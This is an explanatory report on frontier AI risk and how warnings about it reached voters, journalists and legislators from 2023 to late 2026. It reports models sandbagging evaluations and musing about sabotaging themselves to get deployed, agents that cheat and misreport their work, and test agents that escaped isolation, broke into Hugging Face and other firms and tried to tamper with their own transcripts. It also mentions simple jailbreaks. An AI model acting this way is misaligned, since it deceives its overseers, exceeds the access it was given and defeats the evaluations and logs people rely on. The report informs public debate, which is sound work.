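# Frontier AI risk in public and legislative debate

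## What is a frontier model, and what do people fear it could do?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models in existence or in development at a given time. General-purpose means that a single model can draft a contract, write computer code, answer questions about chemistry and operate other software, whereas most earlier AI programs did one job, such as filtering spam. A model that was at the frontier two years ago is unremarkable today. The companies developing frontier models in late 2026 include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google. Some leading AI scientists and the heads of several of these companies have warned that future models could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. Voters, journalists and legislators now argue about those warnings, often using the same words to mean different things.

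### How a model gets its abilities

Engineers write ordinary software line by line, so if a payroll program prints the wrong sum, they can look for the line responsible. Developers produce frontier models through deep learning, a process that *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes for policymakers. Data pass through many layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, or weight. During training, a program gives the model an example, such as a passage with the next word hidden, compares the model's output with the real word, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the result is a set of billions or trillions of numbers. No single number is an instruction to perform a task, such as writing a sonnet or declining a request for poison, and researchers often cannot trace how a given input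 led to a given output.

Developers then train the model further so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. But users have got past these safeguards by writing in a language that is rare in the training data, or just by putting a forbidden request into the past tense.

Campaigners use the slogan "AI is grown, not built", which García Martínez recommends in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* for explaining the subject to politicians. The slogan describes the weights fairly but leaves out how much developers choose, including the data, the training objective and the later corrections.

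Nobody can determine a model's abilities by inspecting its weights, so developers test for them, but pre-release tests can miss a good deal. Bengio and colleagues call this shortfall an "evaluation gap". A model can pass a multiple-choice medical exam and still give unsafe advice to real patients, and no team of testers can anticipate everything that hundreds of millions of users will try. Recent models can also often distinguish a test from real use. During one evaluation, the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model raised the possibility that it was being tested and continued, "Should we purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed?" In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of ability when researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. A reassuring result may therefore mean that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or only that the test failed to reveal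 it.

AI models' abilities have changed so fast that descriptions from 2025 are misleading. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a paper whose authors include academics and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, reports that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days. In 2023, they were limited to tasks that take a few seconds. At Anthropic, AI systems wrote over 80% of approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Many of these systems work as agents, meaning that they carry out long chains of actions on a computer with little human involvement. They also sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done. OpenAI's GPT-6 cannot complete some debugging tasks that the company's experienced researchers can.

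### Three feared routes to catastrophe

In the public debate, "doom" covers several different scenarios. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* sorts them into people using powerful AI to cause harm, AI escaping human control, and AI improving AI faster than anyone can follow.

Misuse means using an AI model to do harm, for example by building a weapon or attacking a computer network. The standard example is a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make one. A model can supply knowledge, including expert-level laboratory instructions, but not ingredients or manual skill, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much those physical obstacles still hold people back. Chan and colleagues add that defence might lag even if AI speeds up the design of both viruses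 and vaccines, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop or correct it. The closest thing to a real case happened in mid-2026. According to Chan and colleagues, OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 internal agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the rest. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board and got onto the internet without authorisation. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to obtain private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own activity. A system does not need consciousness or malice to act this way, because it may find a better way to pursue its goal than the one its developers had in mind.

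The Hugging Face break-in was a failure of containment, which is only part of the feared scenario. A system would also have to keep running despite attempts to shut it down, carry out long plans and hide what it was doing. It would need a tendency to use those abilities against its operators and a setting that allowed it to. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 could not do this, but their evidence predates the break-in. They also report that experts still disagree about the risk. Some think human extinction by this route is plausible, while others expect that the necessary abilities will never arise or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

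Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI builds better AI, which in turn builds better AI, with less and less human involvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design still better machines and leave human intelligence "far behind". The imagined end point is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats recursive improvement as one possible way of getting there, and an explosively fast one if the systems need no human help. The process could involve a whole laboratory of agents, human staff and computers rather than one program rewriting itself.

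Anthropic offers the most concrete example. By its own figures, the proportion of its research and development work that AI systems completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* states that AI has begun to automate more of the process of building itself. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published an outside check, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.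 The estimate of the pace is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous rate depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Faster research with AI assistance falls well short of a self-sustaining loop, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns against treating it as proof of one. Whether such a loop would accelerate depends on the returns to research effort, which Chan and colleagues call r. If AI systems did all the research, each advance would enlarge or speed up the AI workforce, but the next would take more work to find because the easy ones would be gone. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the gains in the workforce and progress fades. At exactly 1 the pace stays constant, and above 1 it accelerates for as long as r stays there. Ho and Whitfill used historical data to estimate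 r for three subfields of AI research, and their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. At those values the pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half, and a year's progress at today's speed would then take about five weeks.

That calculation makes the large assumption that there are no other obstacles. Experiments need computing power, training data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and a single training run can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and, on computing power, mixed.

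People fear recursive self-improvement, though it would not itself injure anybody, because it would leave less time to deal with misuse and loss of control. Humans would also take less part in the research, and so lose the chance and the expertise to notice that something has gone wrong. A flawed system could pass its flaws on to its successors before anyone had examined it.

### How large, how soon, how likely

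Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage, though each law and study sets its own figure. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. An engineered epidemic that killed a million people would be catastrophic but not existential, because the survivors would rebuild. A person who thinks extinction is far-fetched can still take catastrophic risk seriously, and would have reason to support many safeguards, such as better security around dangerous pathogens.

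The feared harms also differ in whether they have already happened. Criminals use AI for fraud, blackmail and fake sexual images of real people, and state-associated hackers use it in their operations. These harms have victims and case files, though Bengio and colleagues note that there is little systematic data on how widespread they are. The case that AI could cause human extinction rests on laboratory experiments, modelling and theoretical argument. Some events fit both categories, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which harmed a company and is also evidence about what more capable systems might do, though the strength of that evidence is disputed.

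Journalists ask people for their p(doom), short for the probability of doom, which Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains as a best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. It is a personal judgement. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of past fires, but there are no such records for superintelligence. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that forecasters are usually kept honest by defining the event, setting a deadline and waiting, which works badly when the event is the death of everyone. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies today's models, puts the figure at 10% to 20% and says that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

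The figures are also hard to compare because they can refer to different outcomes and time frames. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the odds of human extinction within a decade above 10%, in a remark that helped set off public alarm in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a wider category with no date, so the two could hold identical views. Other experts do disagree. The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist, thinks doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust.

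A guess can still be a reason to act. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) calculates that if mathematicians could lower the chance of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, a thousandth of everyone alive. The multiplication is correct, but no one could measure whether the chance had changed by that much, so the figure of eight million is only as reliable as the guess behind it.

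Forecasts of AI disasters short of human extinction are easier to assess, because people can check them against what happens. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters estimate the odds of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

### What non-specialists need from an explanation

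Framing, a term from the study of public opinion, helps to explain why people react so differently to the same facts. It means choosing which aspect of an issue to stress, which shapes what the audience thinks the issue is about. A town council might present a new cycle lane as a safe way to school, while shopkeepers along the road present it as the loss of twelve parking spaces. Both descriptions are true, but they start different arguments. Axios gives a similar example for AI. Inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10% can express enormous uncertainty. If Boeing's head of safety gave the same figure for the company's next generation of aircraft, it would be an admission of negligence. The comparison is vivid, but it makes the AI figure seem more solid than it is, because aviation engineers have crash records to work from and AI researchers have no equivalent.

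Salience is how high an issue ranks for people among everything else they care about, as distinct from their opinion of it. Someone may want the public library to open on Sundays and still choose a candidate because of the rent. Extinction risk also competes with other complaints about AI. Americans were becoming more negative about AI because of jobs, power bills and data centres well before extinction came up.

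Voters mostly need to know what would happen, whether it is happening yet, and what a figure like 10% means. Journalists need to know who made an estimate, which event it covers, and by what date, so that they can attribute and check it. News reports quickly lose details. For example, the summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) gives only the factor of two and omits METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9.

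Legislators and their staff mainly lack time. García Martínez, who works for the British campaign group ControlAI, briefed more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. She estimates that 80% to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, and most of those had occasionally used a chatbot for simple tasks. Members of Parliament typically had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". These are an advocate's impressions of her own meetings, but the staffing constraint is real. She advises avoiding jargon, starting from what the listener already accepts, and leaving politicians with an argument they can repeat in their own words when a constituent asks why they took a position.

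## How did the concern leave expert circles?

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that machines would one day take control away from people. Later that decade, another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, warned that nobody would be able to stop intelligent machines from pursuing their own objectives, according to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). Nobody could yet build such machines, and for half a century mostly academics discussed the idea. A small network of researchers, philosophers and donors later took it up. Politicians had little reason to listen until November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and they could try an early version of the technology themselves.

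### 2023: letters, hearings and a summit

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter to AI laboratories. The signatories asked for a pause of at least six months in training any model more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released eight days earlier, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They gave several reasons, including propaganda and lost jobs as well as loss of control, so people could agree with the letter without worrying about extinction. No laboratory paused, and Musk launched his own AI company that summer.

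Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued for two decades that superhuman AI would be lethal, refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too short. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite, worldwide halt and wrote that the most likely result of continuing was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". When a reporter asked the White House press secretary about the claim the next day, people in the briefing room laughed.

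Geoffrey Hinton was harder to laugh at. He left Google at the start of May so that he could speak freely about the risks. Two weeks later a Senate subcommittee held the first widely watched hearing on the new models, with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as its main witness. Altman told the senators that if the technology went wrong, it could go "quite wrong", and suggested a federal agency to license the most capable models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but supposed that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs.

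On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which was much harder to misread. Its single sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The organisers kept it short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. Hinton and Bengio signed it. Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* also lists top executives of OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic among the signatories, as well as Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman with a computer science degree.

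The sentence calls for no pause, law or deadline. A chief executive could therefore easily sign it and go on training larger models, which probably explains why the list of signatories was so impressive. But it also gave journalists and politicians the word "extinction" above the names of people in the industry, which the March letter had not.

In July the same Senate subcommittee heard testimony from Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Amodei warned that within two to three years AI could help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. By the end of the summer Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had proposed a licensing regime that would require companies developing advanced models to register with a federal agency. The agency could audit the models and issue or withhold licences.

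In Britain, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak convened a summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models. The declaration was not binding, but the summit led to lasting institutions. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test frontier models, and the participating governments backed a scientific review under Bengio that became the *International AI Safety Report*.

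### 2024 and 2025: governments lose interest, campaigners do not

Some policy specialists thought the concern had gone too far. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, made this argument before the Bletchley summit. By the following spring, the US Senate's leaders had moved on to other aspects of AI.

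Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had spent months organising briefings with executives, campaigners and researchers. In May 2024 he and three colleagues from both parties published a road map for AI legislation. They called for a large increase in federal research spending and left most of the rules to the Senate's committees. According to Roll Call, the road map and its accompanying material mentioned existential risk only once, in a note that some participants in one briefing were "quite concerned" about severe harm while others were more optimistic. Christina Montgomery of IBM told a Schumer briefing that AI was not an existential risk and that the country did not need a licensing regime.

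A few senators objected to the omission. Two Republican senators, including Mitt Romney, had joined a Democrat and an independent in April to propose federal oversight of frontier models to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Romney did not expect the proposal to pass that year, "because we move as slow as molasses". Lieu and a colleague put a narrower measure into the House's draft defence bill. It required a human to take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The measure addressed one way that AI could contribute to mass death, and legislators could understand it without forming a view about superintelligence.

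Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who co-led its work on controlling future systems, resigned in the same week that the road map appeared. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His post drew 6.1 million views, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, judges that much of the public saw the departures as another episode in the company's boardroom drama. In February 2025, when governments met in Paris for a successor to the Bletchley summit, US Vice President JD Vance opened his speech by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

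With official interest at a low point, campaigners went directly to the public. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers grow AI systems whose goals they cannot specify or check, so a system far more intelligent than people would probably end up wanting something its makers did not intend. It would have uses for the energy and materials people need to live, and it would win any contest over those resources. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide halt.

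A press profile that the blogger Currier excerpts describes the book as a "mass-market version" of the case the pair had been making to insiders for years. Asked about the benefits that a halt would delay, Yudkowsky conceded that AI could make a great tutor and help to discover drugs, then asked whether that was "worth exterminating all life on Earth". This answer is convincing only to people who already accept the claim in the book's title. The lost medicines matter a good deal to anyone who thinks the danger is a few per cent, or can be reduced as AI development continues.

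The book became a bestseller, and Soares kept presenting its argument to live audiences. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard, where attendees estimated the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) matched the two sets of answers for 89 people.

A month after the book came out, the Future of Life Institute published a shorter and much more drastic text than its 2023 letter. The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak, as well as Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser,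 and Prince Harry. The coalition now reached well beyond technology, but it no longer included the chief executives. Altman and Amodei had both signed the 2023 sentence about extinction, but neither signed this call for a prohibition, which would apply to their own companies.

### Summer 2026: the models get out

Until July 2026, anyone describing loss of control to an outsider had to rely on laboratory experiments and thought experiments. Then, on 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI acknowledged that its models were responsible. According to *AISN #78*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, the models included the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful one that the public could not yet use. They were trying to get the answers to one of their cybersecurity tests, though nobody had told them to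 steal them. They were loose on the internet for several days before OpenAI realised, and they also got into other companies' systems.

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that three of its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during testing. The incidents went back to April. One model had tried to access money without permission. Meta reported a similar case in early August.

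The damage seems to have been limited. OpenAI had removed the models' guardrails to measure their full hacking ability, which makes the skills they showed less alarming, and some observers made the same point about Anthropic's cases. But this does not explain why the models chose a target no one had assigned, or why Anthropic took months to notice.

Campaigners immediately treated the incidents as evidence. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and urged the government to act before the next one became a disaster. Researchers later used the incident in tests of which messages persuade voters. On 28 July more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They noted that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research, and that no single firm or country could easily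 slow down while its rivals kept going. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace the work deliberately. By September more than 1,300 people had signed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

On 10 August, 19 House Democrats wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson to demand open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. The letter from Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) describes the incidents as serious in themselves and as a possible "canary in the coal mine" for worse to come if models keep advancing without regulation. The members mention a "much larger catastrophe", but their examples are hospitals and banks, and they then turn to mass unemployment. The letter does not use the words "extinction" or "superintelligence". The members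 treated the break-ins as a matter of security and corporate negligence, which legislators can ask questions about without first taking a position on whether AI could cause human extinction.

### September 2026: Coxon and Hubinger

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was not widely known, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He accused OpenAI's staff of failing to grasp the stakes, and said Anthropic's staff understood them well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would be as careful. He added that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

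Within days the post had over 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Some news reports said 100 million people had seen it, but the number of people was probably much smaller than the number of views, because X counts a view each time it displays a post and one person can see the same post many times.

According to Axios, a reply from inside the company made the warning far more explosive. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". In the same post, he put the chance above 10% within a decade. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were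 more concerned. He described existing techniques as "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

Specialists were already familiar with this concern. Nolan notes that in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control. Hubinger's figure was close to an average published four years earlier, but the general public was now hearing it from an employee speaking in the first person.

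Many people suspected that the warnings were a sales pitch. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and saying that its product could end the world implied that the product was powerful. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, report the charge that AI companies exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite rules that would suit the biggest firms. As evidence against the charge, they cite months of conversations with dozens of insiders, who had sounded "increasingly spooked". Coxon had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares were due to vest, so he stood to gain nothing from a higher price. Giving up those shares is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right, or that the colleagues who stayed and kept their shares were sincere.

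Politicians responded within about two days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator who usually opposes regulating technology companies, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, arranged a briefing for colleagues on AI's "extraordinary dangers". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

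Amodei said that weekend that the industry needed to slow down. In remarks that ABC7 reported, he warned that without more work on safeguards, swarming AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within a year, perhaps within six months. Altman wrote the same weekend that pacing did not mean stopping, but that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". In *AISN #81*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write that the two chief executives' statements added to a surge of public attention that Coxon had begun. President Trump called the safety concerns a "hoax", according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026).

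The posts also moved at least one person who rejected their premise. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport describes the Anthropic employees' apparent willingness to risk disaster for a futurist vision as his "last straw" and calls for outside intervention. A warning can win support for regulation even among people who think it is false, if the people issuing it alarm them enough.

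### The theme reaches the Chinese Communist Party's journal

Chinese writers had often treated this vocabulary as foreign. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at a leading Beijing university, presents "existential risks" from "frontier models" as an American framing in which US technology companies are both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. China preferred to describe AI safety as a "global public good".

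The official press had begun to shift by February 2026. People's Daily (2026), the party's main newspaper, printed a conversation with the AI scientist Zeng Yi, who doubted that the usual method of training models on human feedback would work for superintelligence. The English version, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), ends with Zeng's personal view that it is better to "slow down a bit" than to risk leading humanity into an irreversible situation.

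On 16 November the theme appeared in an essay in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, which officials read for guidance on doctrine. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of breaking away from human constraint. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations, and that major risks that threaten human survival might even emerge. Eleven days later, *Qiushi* repeated the passage word for word in a web article drawn from the essay, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

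*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post also gives reasons for caution. Some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and the Chinese phrase for "intelligence explosion" can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The essay's author also does not propose slowing down.

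The warning is also a single sentence, listed after deepfakes, attacks on water and power networks, and autonomous weapons. Much of the rest is about poorer countries' lack of access to AI and unnamed states that impose export controls and form exclusive clubs. The author wants AI kept under human control at all times, but proposes that countries begin cooperating on less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health. The party now uses extinction as another argument for the kind of global governance that Beijing already wanted.

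### Why 2026 and not 2023?

Coxon's argument was not new. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier departures or mass statements from inside the leading companies since 2023, several of them by more senior people. Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 is the most useful comparison, because he worked for the same company and used similar language ("the world is in peril") on the same website. He got about a million views in 48 hours, while Coxon got a hundred times as many seven months later. The counts cover slightly different periods, but that alone can't explain such a large gap.

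Some differences between 2023 and 2026 are documented. Hinton and the signatories of 2023 were describing systems that did not yet exist. By September 2026, AI models had become far more capable and had broken into real companies, and current employees backed Coxon publicly within days. Lichtenberg adds that no earlier episode had produced such an immediate and bipartisan political response. The speed was new, but Blumenthal and Hawley had already worked together across party lines in 2023, as had Romney's group in 2024.

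Any explanation of which difference caused the surge is conjecture. Lichtenberg's preferred explanation is that the public was already angry about data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI. Data centres were not a political issue in May 2023, but three separate tracking efforts found that American opinion turned against them in February and March 2026. On 18 July, two days after Hugging Face's announcement, a conservative group called Humans First coordinated 142 protests against them across 42 states. The explanation is plausible, because people who already resent an industry over their electricity bills may be readier to believe that it is reckless in other ways, and the timing fits. But the break-ins also fell between Sharma's post and Coxon's, so comparing the two resignations cannot separate the effect of anger about data centres from the effect of the hacking.

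Luck may explain much of the concern's spread. Lichtenberg borrows the idea of an "availability cascade" from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible because they keep encountering it, so they repeat it, and others then encounter it more often. The trigger can be nearly arbitrary, such as which large account happens to share a post in its first hour. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous audience is no evidence that he was more right than Sharma. The agreement may also be shallower than it looks, since many people will have repeated the claim without examining it.

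If resentment of the industry did bring the extinction warning into politics, the alliance between populists and safety advocates is awkward. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* raises the possibility that popular anger at AI companies is the only way to get political attention for existential risk. The same article reports that Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, has accused established safety groups of "coziness around AI development". It also reports that in primary elections in North Carolina and California, safety advocates found themselves opposing progressives who gave existential risks little weight.

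## Which risks are named most often, and by whom?

Experts, legislators and AI companies all put weapons and cyberattacks at or near the top of their lists of AI risks. When asked about AI's impact, ordinary Americans mentioned jobs most often. The four groups may disagree less than this suggests, because nobody has asked them all the same question. The experts scored a list of risks researchers gave them, the companies chose dangers they could test for, the legislators asked about matters their committees handle, and the survey of the public dealt with everyday chatbots.

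### What 272 experts fear

The best source for a ranking by specialists is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). It reports the results of a Delphi panel, a method for collecting expert judgement where data are scarce. Panel members answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, then see the others' answers and reasons, and can change their own answers in the next round. Anonymity makes it harder for a prominent member to sway the group, and the written reasons help expose disagreements that arise only because people read a question differently. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

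The researchers used an existing catalogue of 24 kinds of AI risk. For each risk in their own field, panellists divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity to show how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. An expert who put 15 points on the top level, "catastrophic", gave it a 15% chance. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

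"Dangerous capabilities", "competitive dynamics" (companies or countries cutting corners in a race) and "weapons and cyberattacks" tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The concentration of power (3.47) and false information (3.44) were so close behind that the order of the five means little. Their estimated chances of catastrophe differ more, from 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks down to 12.8% for false information. Those first two categories overlap, and an AI model that helped someone make a biological weapon would belong in both. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI as a tool, while "dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether a criminal or the AI system itself exploits them.

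The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new safeguards. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining these estimates into an overall chance of at least one catastrophe, which would be about 85% if the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance. They did not ask for a combined probability, and the risks are probably not independent, since a reckless race between companies would make several of them worse at once.

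"Catastrophic" also covers events of very different severity. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion in damage but killed fewer than 2,000 people, so an expert who was thinking about money could have given a high probability without expecting mass death. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it partly because estimates of the damage from some risks already exceeded that. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at 800 million deaths instead of one million produced far lower probabilities for 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%.

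Some of the experts volunteered, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it. Each expert scored only risks in their own specialities, so 34 people were eligible to judge environmental harm and 163 to judge the opacity of AI systems. Specialists also tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. A panel like this can show which dangers informed people take seriously and their reasons, but not how often catastrophes will happen.

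One question avoided the problem of specialities by asking every expert to pick, from all 24 risks, up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8%, the concentration of power by 23.5%, and large-scale disinformation by 22.1%. Since even the top risk was chosen by only about a quarter of the panel, telling a legislator that experts fear one risk above all greatly oversimplifies their views.

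The panel also estimated the risks if governments and companies took affordable precautions. The estimated chance of catastrophe fell to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from 17% to 9% for AI that pursues its own goals. The researchers deliberately left the precautions vague, so the panel was not endorsing any particular law.

### What legislators ask about

Legislators have not ranked the risks, but records of their meetings show which ones concern them. On 16 April 2026 a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held a roundtable with AI executives, academics and people who use AI in large companies. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), the members' worries had little in common. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be giving sensitive government data to chatbots. William Timmons, a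 South Carolina Republican, asked about a ban on AI pornography that uses a real person's likeness. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a military AI system might block lethal action on moral grounds, which is nearly the opposite of what most campaigners worry about. Min, a California Democrat, feared "a revolution" and expected voters to feel the effects of AI very soon.

Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, told the members, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but added that the government should seriously fund AI safety research. Many members were also worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had restricted to selected customers because it appeared to be good at hacking. One roundtable is a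 small sample, and reporters tend to pick out the most striking questions. Still, Crane raised the possibility of human destruction at an ordinary subcommittee meeting, three months before the Hugging Face break-in.

A Senate hearing on 19 September 2023 covered a much narrower range of risks. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's transcript, *Advanced Technology* (2023), records Maggie Hassan, the New Hampshire Democrat who chaired the hearing, saying that Congress had paid less attention to "so-called catastrophic risks", with the example of AI that helps terrorists develop and use unconventional weapons. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official, testified about cheap armed drones, engineered pathogens and forged media. Jeff Alstott of RAND, a research organisation, warned that without safeguards AI would eventually let a lone actor cause a pandemic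 that killed millions.

Loss of control came up only in passing. Hassan wanted AI that could not easily "behave in unexpected ways", and Alstott listed "progressively more general intelligence" as a threat after biological, cyber and nuclear weapons. The emphasis on weapons is unsurprising, since a subcommittee on emerging threats held the hearing and its subject was national security. A committee responsible for schools or consumer protection would probably have asked about children.

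### What companies test for

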